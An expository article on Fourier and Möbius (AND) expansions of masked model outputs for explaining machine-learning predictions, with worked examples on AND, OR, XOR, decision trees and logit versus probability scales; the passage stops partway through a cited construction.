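# Fourier-sparse Boolean functions: how degree and term structure determine how hard a model output is to explain

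## How can a model output be written as a sum over sets of inputs?

A Boolean function takes a string of zeros and ones as its input. In the analysis of Boolean functions, such a function is written as a weighted sum of simpler ones, usually parities, which depend only on whether a chosen set of positions contains an odd or an even number of ones. A function is Fourier-sparse if a few parities have nearly all of the weight. In recent years, researchers have used this mathematics to try to explain machine-learning models. They want to know which parts of an input, alone or together, produced a given output. When they can switch each part on or off, this becomes a question about a Boolean function.

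This switching is called masking. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) gave the film review "Her acting never fails to impress" to a version of the language model BERT that classifies sentiment. The full sentence scored +0.98, which is strongly positive. With "never" masked, the score fell to −0.96 because nothing was left to reverse "fails". Each of the two words is negative by itself, but the pair is strongly positive, and an explanation that assigns one number to each word cannot represent this. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) reported that single-word methods credit positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails" in the same sentence, which hides the double negative.

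We number the inputs from 1 to n and write [n] for the whole set. A mask is a subset S of [n]. The inputs in S stay (state 1), and a removal rule replaces the others (state 0), for instance with a placeholder token. The review has n = 6 words, and masking "never" corresponds to S = {1, 2, 4, 5, 6}. The value function f(S) is the real number that the model outputs for the mask S, so a different review has a different f. For classifiers, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the logit of the predicted class, which is the raw score before the model converts it into a probability. For generated text, it uses perplexity, which measures how improbable the original answer is to the model given the masked text.

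Besides words, Butler and colleagues treat sentences, image patches and a model's attention heads as inputs. In one case study, the inputs are training images, and f(S) describes how well a network classifies a test image after training only on the images in S. Each input has two states, so f has 2^n values, one for each mask. That is 64 values for the six-word review, about a million for 20 inputs and about 10^30 for 100.

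### Parities and ANDs

The Fourier expansion writes the value function as a sum of parities, with one coefficient F(T) for every set T of inputs:

f(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ [n] of F(T) · (−1)^|S∩T|

F(T) = (1/2^n) · Σ over all S ⊆ [n] of (−1)^|S∩T| · f(S)

The factor (−1)^|S∩T| is +1 when the mask keeps an even number of the inputs in T and −1 when it keeps an odd number. The second formula multiplies each output by this sign and averages over all masks. The coefficient therefore measures the correlation between the function and the parity of the number of kept inputs in T, as de Wolf (2008) describes in *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube*.

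The Möbius expansion uses ANDs in place of parities. The AND of a set T equals 1 if the mask keeps every input in T and 0 otherwise, so only the sets inside S contribute to f(S):

f(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of a(T)

a(T) = Σ over all S ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T|−|S|) · f(S)

Game theorists call the ANDs unanimity games and the coefficient a(T) the Harsanyi dividend. The dividend is the amount that a coalition T produces beyond what the smaller coalitions within it account for. When T contains two or more inputs, this surplus is an interaction. In the film review, the 64 Möbius coefficients add up to +0.98. Masking "never" removes the 32 coefficients of sets containing that word and lowers the output to −0.96, so those 32 must sum to 1.94.

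Both expansions are exact, and every value function has exactly one of each. For parities, O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2021) gives the reason: the 2^n parities span the 2^n-dimensional vector space of functions on n bits, so they are a basis. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, derive the formulas that convert the coefficients in one basis into those in the other. The full list of coefficients in a given basis is the function's spectrum in that basis. The spectrum has 2^n coefficients, as many as the function has values, so it is more compact than the list of values only if most of the coefficients are zero or close to it.

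Computing a(T) takes only the masks that lie inside T, with everything outside T removed. For example, a({never}) is the difference between the model's output on a review consisting only of the word "never" and its output on a blank review. Computing F(T) takes all 2^n masks, so F({never}) reflects the word's effect averaged over all 32 combinations of the other five words. Specifically, −2F({i}) is the average change in the output when input i goes from removed to kept, known as the Banzhaf value. Because of the sign convention, a negative Fourier coefficient on a single input means that keeping the input raises the output on average.

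Papers differ on whether S lists the inputs that are kept or the ones that are removed, and *SPEX* (Kang et al.) uses both conventions within a few paragraphs. Swapping 0 and 1 flips the sign of the Fourier coefficient F(T) when T has odd size, but doesn't change any magnitudes. The choice matters more in the Möbius basis, because an AND of absent inputs is a different function from an AND of present ones. Here, 1 always means that an input is kept.

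### Two inputs worked by hand

Hold the other four words of the review in place and let only "never" (input 1) and "fails" (input 2) vary. Suppose, with numbers invented for easy arithmetic, that the output is 1 with neither word, −1 with "never" alone, −3 with "fails" alone and 7 with both. The Fourier coefficients are signed averages of these four values:

F(∅) = (1 − 1 − 3 + 7)/4 = 1

F({1}) = (1 + 1 − 3 − 7)/4 = −2

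F({2}) = (1 − 1 + 3 − 7)/4 = −1

F({1,2}) = (1 + 1 + 3 + 7)/4 = 3

The Möbius coefficients are successive differences:

a(∅) = 1

a({1}) = −1 − 1 = −2

a({2}) = −3 − 1 = −4

a({1,2}) = 7 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 12

Either list rebuilds the function.

| Words kept | Output | Sum of parities | Sum of ANDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 − 2 − 1 + 3 | 1 |
| "never" | −1 | 1 + 2 − 1 − 3 | 1 − 2 |
| "fails" | −3 | 1 − 2 + 1 − 3 | 1 − 4 |
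| both | 7 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 | 1 − 2 − 4 + 12 |

The Möbius list reads almost like a gloss on the sentence: each negative word pulls the score down, and the two together push it up by 12. The Fourier list contains the same information, though one has to work to see it. Grabisch and Labreuche's conversion formulas lead from one list to the other:

a(T) = (−2)^|T| · Σ over all S ⊇ T of F(S)

F(T) = (−1)^|T| · Σ over all S ⊇ T of a(S)/2^|S|

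For the pair, the first formula gives 4 · 3 = 12. For "never" it gives −2 · (−2 + 3) = −2.

### Degree, sparsity and fit

The degree of a function in a given basis is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. The example has degree 2. A function has the same degree in the Fourier and Möbius bases, because both conversion formulas compute the coefficient of a set T from the coefficients of T and larger sets only. If all coefficients above size d are zero in one basis, they are also zero in the other. A function is sparse in a basis if it has few non-zero coefficients there, and dense if it has exponentially many. Unlike degree, sparsity depends on the basis, so the same function can be sparse in one and dense in the other.

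Real models seldom produce coefficients that are exactly zero, so researchers ask how well a short sum approximates f. They fit a surrogate f̂, a simpler function with few terms, and measure its faithfulness:

R² = 1 − Σ (f̂(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²

Both sums run over all masks, and f̄ is the mean of f. R² is the share of the variance of the value function that the surrogate reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a surrogate that always returns the mean, and negative for a surrogate that does worse than the mean. A long text has too many masks to run all 2^n, so experimenters estimate R² from a random sample. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues drew 10,000 test masks for each input.

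In the Fourier basis, one can compute R² directly from the coefficients because the parities are orthogonal. The product of the parities of two different sets is the parity of the inputs that belong to exactly one of them. This is +1 on half of all masks and −1 on the other half, so it averages to zero. When one squares the Fourier sum and averages over masks, the cross terms therefore vanish, and the squared Fourier coefficients add up to the mean square of f (Parseval's identity). In the example, the mean square is (1 + 1 + 9 + 49)/4 = 15, and the squared coefficients are 1 + 4 + 1 + 9 = 15. The coefficient of the empty set is the mean of f, so the other three squares add up to the variance, 14.

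With ANDs, the cross terms remain. The ANDs of two sets both equal 1 on every mask that keeps every input in either set, so the average of their product is never zero. In the example, the squared Möbius coefficients therefore sum to 165 rather than to the mean square of 15.

Dropping the Fourier term for "fails" lowers R² by exactly 1/14, to 0.93. Dropping the term for the pair instead lowers it by 9/14, to 0.36, which is the best any surrogate without interactions can reach here. If the pair is deleted from the Möbius list and the other coefficients are left unchanged, the surrogate returns −5 for the full text, where the model returns 7, and R² is −1.57. Deleting "never" as well raises R² to −0.86, because the two errors partly cancel. A short Möbius list can still be a good surrogate, but its coefficients need refitting, and their sizes alone are a poor guide to which ones to keep.

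Published values of R² may be uncentred. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues divide by the sum of f² without subtracting the mean. They say they generally define f to have mean zero, in which case the two versions agree. Otherwise the uncentred version gives a higher score. If 10 is added to every value in the example, a surrogate that always returns the mean scores 0.90 on the uncentred version and 0 on the centred one.

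The other caution is that the average runs mostly over heavily damaged text. A uniformly random mask keeps each input with probability one half, so for a review of 256 words, more than 99 per cent of masks keep between 104 and 152 words. A high R² is evidence that the surrogate predicts the model's output on such text. The intact review corresponds to only one of the 2^256 masks and has practically no weight in the score, even though its output is the one being explained.

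### Senses of "hard to explain"

Under these definitions, "hard to explain" can mean several things, and a model output can be hard to explain in one sense but easy in another.

An output may need many terms, but that number is meaningful only for a specified basis. For example, an AND of d inputs is one Möbius term but 2^d Fourier terms.

Finding the terms may take many queries, meaning runs of the model on different masks, even when there are few terms. For example, an output might be 1 when 20 particular words out of 100 are all present and 0 otherwise. Its Möbius spectrum has one non-zero coefficient, yet a random mask keeps all 20 words only about once in a million tries. Starting from the full text and removing one word at a time finds all 20 within 100 further runs, so the number of queries needed depends heavily on the choice of masks. The total computation also depends on how much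 each query takes. When the inputs are training images, as in the case study by Butler and colleagues, each query means training a new network.

Summarising the function may take a lot of computation, even with complete access to the model and unlimited queries. The best-known summary is the Shapley value, which gives each input one number by splitting every Möbius coefficient equally among the members of its set. In the two-word example, "never" receives −2 + 6 = 4 and "fails" receives −4 + 6 = 2. In general, the sum for a single input runs over 2^(n−1) sets. It is easy to compute from a short list of terms, and Butler and colleagues point out that simple formulas give all the popular scores from a sparse surrogate.

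Finally, the result may be difficult for a person to read. A function that adds up the effects of 500 words is easy to query and summarise, but it still leaves the reader with 500 numbers. An interaction entry such as "+12 for these two words together" makes sense only next to the entries for each word alone, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to parse than single-input scores. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues add that reviewing interactions by hand can be slow and that the useful ways to display them differ between text and images.

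## How many terms do AND, OR and XOR need?

AND, OR and XOR are the simplest ways d inputs can act together. Suppose the inputs are sentences, and f is 1 when a model answers a question correctly and 0 when it doesn't. If the model needs all d sentences, f is an AND. If any one sentence is enough, f is an OR, which equals 1 whenever the mask keeps at least one input. An XOR equals 1 when the mask keeps an odd number of inputs. Stacked negations in a film review come close to an XOR, because each negation reverses the verdict. All three functions have degree d in both bases, but their number of terms ranges from one to 2^d.

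A single substitution gives all the counts. Write m_i for the state of input i (1 if kept, 0 if removed) and χ_i for (−1)^(m_i), the parity of that input alone. Then, as de Wolf notes,

χ_i = 1 − 2m_i, and therefore m_i = (1 − χ_i)/2

An AND is a product of m's and a parity is a product of χ's. To write either in terms of the other, we replace each factor with its two-term expression and multiply out.

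### AND

For an AND of d inputs this gives

m_1 · m_2 · … · m_d = (1 − χ_1)/2 · … · (1 − χ_d)/2 = (1/2^d) · Σ over all T ⊆ [d] of (−1)^|T| · χ_T

where χ_T is the product of the χ_i in T. Each of the d brackets offers a choice between 1 and −χ_i, which makes 2^d products, one for each set T. No two of them are alike, so nothing cancels. The AND is one term in the Möbius basis, with coefficient 1, and 2^d terms in the Fourier basis, each of size 1/2^d, with a minus sign for sets of odd size. For three inputs the Fourier sum is

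(1 − χ_1 − χ_2 − χ_3 + χ_1χ_2 + χ_1χ_3 + χ_2χ_3 − χ_1χ_2χ_3)/8

An output that depends on whether 20 particular words are all present has 1,048,576 nonzero Fourier coefficients, each slightly smaller than a millionth in magnitude. The number of coefficients doubles with each additional word. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, give this growth as their reason for using ANDs instead of parities.

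The number of terms depends on d, the number of inputs the function uses, and not on the length of the text. If a function ignores an input, every set containing that input has Fourier and Möbius coefficients of zero. An AND of three words therefore has eight Fourier terms whether the text has three words or 1,000. When d is small, the number of terms stays small too.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, write two-input AND in both bases, as a single AND term and as Fourier coefficients of 1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4. O'Donnell lists 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2 for the same function because he codes the outputs as +1 for false and −1 for true. Recoding an output from f to 1 − 2f doubles every Fourier coefficient, reverses its sign and adds 1 to the constant. Coefficients from different papers are therefore directly comparable only when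 the papers use the same output coding.

### OR

An OR is 0 only when the mask removes all of its inputs, so it equals 1 − (1 − m_1)(1 − m_2)…(1 − m_d). Multiplying out gives the inclusion–exclusion formula:

OR = Σ over all non-empty T ⊆ [d] of (−1)^(|T|+1) · Π over i in T of m_i

For three inputs, OR is m_1 + m_2 + m_3 − m_1m_2 − m_1m_3 − m_2m_3 + m_1m_2m_3. If either of two sentences is enough for the right answer, each gets +1. Together they would give 2, so the pair gets −1 to bring the total back to 1. With three sentences kept, the singles and pairs add up to 3 − 3 = 0, so the triple gets +1. In general, an OR of d inputs has 2^d − 1 nonzero Möbius coefficients, each +1 or −1.

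The Fourier basis doesn't help. Since 1 − m_i = (1 + χ_i)/2, we get

OR = 1 − (1/2^d) · Σ over all T ⊆ [d] of χ_T

O'Donnell singles out the sum on the right. A function that equals 2^d when all d bits are zero and 0 otherwise has every Fourier coefficient equal to 1. Dividing this function by 2^d and subtracting the result from 1 gives the OR. The OR's constant coefficient is therefore 1 − 1/2^d, the share of masks on which the OR equals 1, and each of its other 2^d − 1 coefficients is −1/2^d.

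### XOR

The product χ_1χ_2…χ_d is the parity of all d inputs, so an XOR with outputs 0 and 1 is

XOR = (1 − χ_1χ_2…χ_d)/2

When its outputs are 0 and 1, the XOR of d inputs has two nonzero Fourier coefficients for every d: 1/2 for the constant and −1/2 for the full set of inputs. If the outputs are +1 and −1, the constant disappears and one term remains.

In the Möbius basis we substitute χ_i = 1 − 2m_i and multiply out. The product of the χ's becomes the sum over all T of (−2)^|T| times the AND of T. Subtracting it from 1 and halving the result cancels the constant and leaves

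a(T) = (−2)^(|T|−1) for every non-empty T ⊆ [d]

One can work out the same numbers by hand. Keeping any single input makes the XOR 1, so each input gets +1. With two inputs kept, the single-input terms add up to 2 but the XOR is 0, so the pair gets −2. With three kept, the single-input and pair terms add up to 3 − 6 = −3 but the XOR is 1, so the triple gets +4. The corrections double in size at each step.

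XOR has the largest Möbius coefficients, in absolute value, that a function with outputs 0 and 1 can have. For a non-empty set T, the formula for a(T) adds half of the 2^|T| outputs and subtracts the other half, so the absolute value of a(T) is at most 2^(|T|−1). XOR reaches this limit for every non-empty T because it is 1 on exactly one of the two halves.

In a simplified version of the film review example, the output is +1 when the mask keeps both or neither of the negative words "never" and "fails", and −1 when it keeps only one. This function is a parity, so its Fourier list has a single entry, F({1,2}) = 1, while its Möbius list has four entries, 1, −2, −2 and 4.

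These counts are for an XOR of the mask bits. An XOR of the data bits can have different counts under some removal rules. For example, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) shows that an XOR of three random data bits has no pairwise Möbius coefficients when the rule averages over the possible values of a removed bit.

The table gives the number of non-zero coefficients and the size of the largest one, ignoring signs.

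| Function | d | Möbius terms | Largest Möbius coefficient | Fourier terms | Largest Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| AND | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| AND | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 |
| OR | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3/4 |
| OR | 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7/8 |
| OR | 10 | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,023/1,024 |
| XOR | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 10 | 1,023 | 512 | 2 | 1/2 |

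The largest Fourier coefficient of an OR is always its constant. The rest are as small as those of an AND.

### Local and global functions

An AND of d inputs is local, since it is 1 for only one of the 2^d patterns of present and absent inputs, while a parity is global, since switching any one input always flips it. De Wolf measures this by the influence of an input, which is the probability that switching it changes the output on a random mask. He gives parity as an extreme case, in which every input has influence 1. An input of an AND matters only if the mask keeps the other d − 1, so its influence is 1/2^(d−1), or 1/512 for ten inputs. An input of an OR has the same influence, since it matters only if the mask removes all the others.

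Global functions can add up to a local one only if they cancel on almost every mask. In the Fourier sum for an AND of d inputs, the term for T contributes +1/2^d if the mask removes an even number of the inputs in T and −1/2^d if it removes an odd number. On the mask that keeps all d inputs, all 2^d terms are positive and sum to 1. On any other mask, exactly half of the terms are negative, so they sum to 0. Because the Fourier expansion is unique, no shorter sum of parities equals the AND.

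Building a parity from ANDs is awkward for a different reason. As a mask keeps more inputs, ANDs switch on and never off, while the parity alternates between 0 and 1, so positive and negative terms have to cancel repeatedly. For a ten-way XOR with all ten inputs present, the 1,023 Möbius coefficients add up to 0, but their absolute values add up to 29,524.

An OR takes many ANDs to write, even though it too differs from a constant on only one pattern, because the number of ANDs depends on which pattern that is. O'Donnell's textbook writes the indicator of a single pattern, a function that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, as a product of d brackets like those above. In the Fourier basis, this indicator always has 2^d terms. In the Möbius basis, each input that must be present contributes a factor m_i, and each input that must be absent contributes a factor 1 − m_i, which doubles the number of terms.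 A pattern with r absent inputs therefore has 2^r Möbius terms. For example, "fails" without "never" has two terms, since m_2(1 − m_1) = m_2 − m_1m_2. An AND is the case r = 0. An OR is 1 minus the indicator for r = d, which has the most terms.

Term counts also set a minimum on how many yes-or-no questions one needs to ask about a mask. *One-way communication complexity and non-adaptive decision trees* (2021) distinguishes the two counts as Möbius sparsity and Fourier sparsity. It shows that if the answers to k AND questions, all chosen in advance, determine a Boolean function, then the function has at most 2^k Möbius terms, because a product of ANDs is again an AND and k of them can generate only 2^k different ones. A ten-way XOR has 1,023 Möbius terms, so it takes ten AND questions, although a single parity question would be enough. The same argument applies to parity questions and Fourier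 terms, because a product of parities is again a parity. A ten-way AND therefore takes ten parity questions, but only one AND question.

Which basis is more convenient also depends on how we perturb the mask. Suppose we randomly drop inputs, keeping each one with probability λ, and average the outputs. The AND of T remains only if all of its inputs are kept, so its coefficient is multiplied by λ^|T| and no new terms appear. The parity of T becomes a weighted sum of the parities of all subsets of T, as Jin and colleagues derive. They prefer ANDs because they study what happens when one adds features to an explanation, and the Fourier basis treats adding and removing features alike. If we instead flip each bit of the mask at random with probability ε, the coefficient of the parity of T is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)^|T| and no new parities appear.

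Jin and colleagues make a sign error in an appendix when they apply random dropping to the two-input AND. They enter all four Fourier coefficients as +1/4, so the sum is (1 + χ_1)(1 + χ_2)/4, which is 1 only when both inputs are absent. This gives a mean output of (2 − λ)²/4, whereas the correct signs give λ²/4. For λ = 1/2, the result is 9/16 instead of 1/16. The error does not affect their general formula.

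### Leaving terms out

In the Fourier spectrum of an AND or an OR of d inputs, all 2^d − 1 coefficients other than the constant have the same size. By Parseval's identity, each of these terms therefore accounts for the same share of the variance, so a few terms can't explain most of it when d is large. The d single-input terms together reach an R² of d/(2^d − 1), which is 0.67 for two inputs, 0.43 for three and 0.01 for ten. Reaching an R² of 0.9 for a ten-way AND takes 921 terms besides the constant.

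For an XOR in the Möbius basis, some terms matter far more than others. If a ten-way XOR is fitted without the AND of all ten inputs, the remaining 1,022 ANDs and a constant reach an R² of exactly 0. This is because ANDs of at most nine inputs span the same functions as parities of at most nine inputs, and the ten-way parity is orthogonal to all of those. Leaving out one nine-way AND instead and refitting the rest lowers R² from 1 to 0.5, while leaving out a single-input term lowers it by only 0.002.

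These figures apply when each function is the whole output. When an AND is one of several effects, leaving it out of a surrogate may barely lower R². A ten-way AND of weight 1 has a variance of about 0.001 over random masks, compared with 0.25 for a single word of weight 1. A surrogate without this AND could still be wrong by 1 on the full text.

### From Fourier to Möbius coefficients

The expansion of a single parity also gives a short derivation of the Fourier-to-Möbius conversion used earlier for the two-word example. Multiplying out the brackets 1 − 2m_i for the inputs in T gives

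χ_T = Σ over all S ⊆ T of (−2)^|S| · Π over i in S of m_i

A value function is the sum of F(T) · χ_T over all T. To find the Möbius coefficient of a set S, we collect everything that multiplies the AND of S. Each parity whose set T contains S contributes (−2)^|S| · F(T), and no other parity contributes anything. Hence

a(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ over all T ⊇ S of F(T)

Grabisch and Labreuche arrive at the same formula by a longer route, through averaged interaction scores from game theory.

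The three functions provide a test.

- For an AND, the sum runs over coefficients (−1)^|T|/2^d. If S leaves out any of the d inputs, half of the sets that contain S have even size and half odd, and the sum is 0. If S is the full set, only the coefficient (−1)^d/2^d is left, and multiplying it by (−2)^d gives 1.
- For an OR and a non-empty S, there are 2^(d−|S|) sets that contain S, each with coefficient −1/2^d. They add up to −1/2^|S|, and multiplying by (−2)^|S| gives (−1)^(|S|+1). For the empty set, the sum of all Fourier coefficients is 1 − 2^d/2^d = 0.
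- For an XOR and a non-empty S, the full set is the only set containing S that has a non-zero coefficient. The result is (−2)^|S| · (−1/2) = (−2)^(|S|−1). For the empty set, 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

The formula also shows where the large numbers come from. In the Möbius coefficient of a set of ten inputs, the Fourier coefficient on that set is multiplied by 2^10. This turns a Fourier coefficient of 1/1,024 into 1 for an AND, and one of 1/2 into 512 for an XOR.

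### Filled-in subsets

In the reverse conversion, an AND term with weight 1 on a set K adds (−1)^|T|/2^|K| to the Fourier coefficient of every subset T of K and doesn't change any other coefficient. An OR of the inputs in K has nonzero Fourier coefficients on the same subsets.

Several entries in a Fourier list can describe a single fact about the model. For a question that takes three sentences to answer, the list contains a constant, three singles, three pairs and one triple, all of size 1/8. All eight entries reflect the one fact that the model needs all three sentences. No two sentences have any effect without the third, so the Möbius coefficient of every pair is 0. The Fourier coefficient of a pair still has size 1/8 because the pair's joint effect is 1 when the third sentence is present and 0 when it is absent, and the coefficient is the average of these, 1/2, divided by 4.

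Apart from the constant term, the Fourier coefficients of an AND and an OR of the same inputs have the same size and differ only in some of their signs. Coefficients for single inputs are negative in both. Coefficients for pairs are positive for an AND, where all the inputs must be true, and negative for an OR, where any one true input is enough.

### Is XOR what makes a function dense?

XOR is dense in the AND basis, but in the Fourier basis it is about as sparse as a function can be. The common shorthand that XOR makes a function dense therefore holds only in the AND basis. AND is dense in the Fourier basis, and OR is the only one of the three that is dense in both.

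Even that depends on which terms one admits. If ANDs of absent inputs count as terms, an OR is a constant minus one such AND. One can also admit ORs directly. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) obtains the coefficients of OR terms by applying the Möbius formula to the value function with kept and removed inputs swapped, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the rule explicitly. In the notation used here, with v for the part of the output that the method assigns to ORs, it is

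I_OR(S) = −Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v([n] \ T)

Here T is the set of inputs that the mask removes. Let v be the OR of the inputs in a set D. Then v is 1 unless T includes all of D, so as a function of T it is 1 minus the AND of D. The constant affects only the empty set, which the method replaces with a separate bias term. The AND has a coefficient of 1 on D and 0 on every other non-empty set, so the OR becomes a single term.

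Using only ORs instead of ANDs would make a d-way OR a single term, but a d-way AND would become an alternating sum of 2^d − 1 ORs. Methods that explain language models in this way therefore allow both kinds of term. An XOR still has 2^d − 1 terms when written in ORs, and its coefficients still grow to 2^(d−1).

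## What happens to the number of terms when terms are combined, and does low degree keep it small?

A model's output is rarely a single AND or XOR. Several groups of inputs usually contribute, and the number of terms depends on how the model combines them. Suppose a passage has nine sentences, and each of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains enough evidence for the right answer. Let A_1, A_2 and A_3 be the ANDs of these groups. A model that accumulates evidence might output the score A_1 + A_2 + A_3, which ranges from 0 to 3. If the output only records whether the answer is right, it is the OR of the three ANDs, which is 1 when at least one group is complete.

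### Adding ANDs and joining them by OR

The sum has three Möbius coefficients, one for each group. In the Fourier basis, each AND has eight terms. The three constant terms merge into one, and the other seven terms of each AND don't overlap with those of the other groups, so the total is 1 + 3 · 7 = 22.

For the OR we multiply out:

OR = 1 − (1 − A_1)(1 − A_2)(1 − A_3) = A_1 + A_2 + A_3 − A_1A_2 − A_1A_3 − A_2A_3 + A_1A_2A_3

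A product of ANDs is the AND of all their inputs, so this gives seven Möbius terms, on sets of three, six and nine sentences. The number of Fourier terms grows much faster. Each bracket 1 − A_i has a constant of 7/8 and seven other coefficients of size 1/8. Choosing one term from each bracket gives 8 · 8 · 8 = 512 products, each a different parity, so none cancel. Every subset of the nine sentences therefore has a non-zero Fourier coefficient, and the degree has risen from three to nine.

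O'Donnell calls an OR of disjoint ANDs of equal size the tribes function, and gives the general formula for it. One of his exercises gives a way to check the count of 512 terms without expanding the function. For a function with outputs 0 and 1, 2^n · F(T) is a sum of +1s and −1s, one for each mask on which the function is 1. If the number of such masks is odd, the sum is odd and can't be zero, so all 2^n Fourier coefficients are non-zero. The OR here is 0 on 7 · 7 · 7 = 343 masks and 1 on the other 169, so all 512 of its coefficients are non-zero.

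Exactly half of all functions with outputs 0 and 1 equal 1 on an odd number of masks, and every such function has all possible Fourier terms. Changing a single output can therefore destroy exact Fourier sparsity. For example, a ten-way XOR has two Fourier terms and equals 1 on 512 of its 1,024 masks. Changing its output on one mask makes that count odd and gives it 1,024 terms.

Generally, if two functions have s and t terms in the same basis, their sum has at most s + t terms and their product at most s · t. Addition is cheap in either basis, while joining functions by AND or OR involves products. Overlapping groups can bring the count down again. The majority of three inputs is the OR of the three possible pairs, but any two of these pairs cover the same three inputs, so the last four terms of the expansion merge into one:

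majority = m_1m_2 + m_1m_3 + m_2m_3 − 2m_1m_2m_3

That is four Möbius terms instead of seven, and the Fourier expansion has five terms out of a possible eight.

### Decision trees

A decision tree combines conditions in a way that keeps both counts under control. It asks about one input at a time, and each answer determines the next question, until it reaches a leaf that contains the output. The depth is the largest number of questions on any path. As a toy example, a tree for the film review might first ask whether the mask keeps "never" (input 1). If so, it outputs 1 when "fails" (input 2) is also present. If not, it outputs 1 when "impress" (input 3) is present. This gives

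f = m_1m_2 + (1 − m_1)m_3 = m_3 + m_1m_2 − m_1m_3

f = 1/2 − χ_2/4 − χ_3/4 + χ_1χ_2/4 − χ_1χ_3/4

The word "never" has no Fourier term of its own, although the tree splits on it first. Keeping the word raises the output as often as it lowers it, so its average effect is zero.

Every mask reaches exactly one leaf, so the function is the sum over leaves of each leaf's output times the indicator of the answers leading to it. For a leaf reached after k questions, this indicator has 2^k Fourier terms, each of degree at most k. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, so the function has at most 2^d · 2^d = 4^d Fourier terms and degree at most d. O'Donnell states both bounds.

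The bound of 4^d counts some sets several times, because paths share their early questions. Each non-empty set with a coefficient consists of the input at some question plus any selection (possibly none) of the inputs asked about earlier on the path. There are at most 2^j questions at distance j from the start, each with 2^j selections, so summing over the d levels gives at most (4^d − 1)/3 sets, plus the empty set. For depth two the limit is six, and the film example has five because one coefficient cancels. If every question asks about a different input and the leaf values are arbitrary real numbers, the tree generally reaches the limit.

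In the Möbius basis, an indicator with r absent inputs has 2^r terms. A full tree of depth d has one leaf for every pattern of yes and no answers, and summing 2^r over the leaves gives 3^d.

Neither bound depends on the length of the text. A tree of depth five has at most 1,024 Fourier terms and 243 Möbius terms, whether the review has six words or 1,000. A sum of 100 such trees has at most 102,400 Fourier terms and still has degree five, which is useful for methods that fit trees to a model's outputs.

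### Logits, probabilities and labels

The last step of a classifier can create interactions by itself. For example, a model with three inputs might have a logit of −3 + 2k, where k is the number of inputs the mask keeps. Each input adds 2 regardless of the others, so the logit has degree one. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts the logit into a probability, which is 0.047, 0.269, 0.731 and 0.953 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first input kept adds 0.22, the second 0.46 and the third 0.22. Because these increases differ, a sum of single-input effects can't reproduce the probabilities.

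The table also includes the label, which is 1 if the logit is positive and 0 otherwise. The label is the majority function from above, so by symmetry all sets of the same size have the same coefficient.

| Inputs in the set | Logit, Möbius | Logit, Fourier | Probability, Möbius | Probability, Fourier | Label, Möbius | Label, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
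| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.48 | 0.06 | −2 | 0.25 |

The probability's largest Möbius coefficient in absolute value belongs to the set of all three inputs, even though the logit has no interactions between them. The coefficient arises because the curve that converts the logit to a probability steepens and then flattens. In the Fourier basis, the single inputs account for 96 per cent of the variance of the probability, so a surrogate without interactions appears very accurate. On the full text, however, that surrogate returns 1.01, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1.

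Conversely, the probability can have degree one while the logit has interactions. For example, if the probability is 0.2 + 0.2k, the logit has Möbius coefficients of −0.17 on each pair and 0.34 on the triple.

Perplexity, the measure used earlier for generated text, behaves similarly because it is the exponential of an average negative log-probability. Suppose four sentences each halve the perplexity of an answer, from 16 with none included to 1 with all four. If k sentences are included, the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity is 4 − k, which is a sum of single effects. The perplexity is 16 · Π(1 − m_i/2), where m_i is 1 if sentence i is included and 0 otherwise. Expanding this product gives every one of the 16 sets T a nonzero Möbius coefficient, 16 · (−1/2)^|T|.

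Interactions that come from the output scale are real features of the quantity being explained. Someone asking why a probability is no higher than 0.95 may well care that the evidence has saturated. But these interactions don't show that the network processes the inputs together. A count of interactions means little unless the author says whether f is a logit, a probability, a perplexity or a label. With 20 inputs, an additive logit has at most 21 terms in either basis, while the corresponding probability can have more than a million.

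### Low degree when there are two possible outputs

Low degree is enough to make a function sparse in both bases if the function has only two possible outputs, which is true of binary labels but not of logits or probabilities.

The argument follows two of O'Donnell's exercises and starts with a function whose outputs are 0 and 1. Its Möbius coefficients are whole numbers, because the formula for a(T) only adds and subtracts outputs. If the function has degree d, sets with more than d elements have coefficient zero, so the conversion formula for F(T) divides these whole numbers by at most 2^d. Every Fourier coefficient is therefore a multiple of 1/2^d. Recoding the outputs as +1 and −1 doubles them, so the Fourier coefficients of a ±1-valued function of degree d ≥ 1 are multiples of 2^(1−d).

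By Parseval's identity, the squares of these coefficients add up to 1, the mean square of the outputs. The square of each non-zero coefficient is at least 4^(1−d), so at most 4^(d−1) coefficients are non-zero. If the outputs are coded as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1, there may be one more, because the recoding can add a constant term.

A construction by Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018), in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, reaches this limit for every degree. For degree two it takes four inputs s, t, x and y, coded as +1 and −1:

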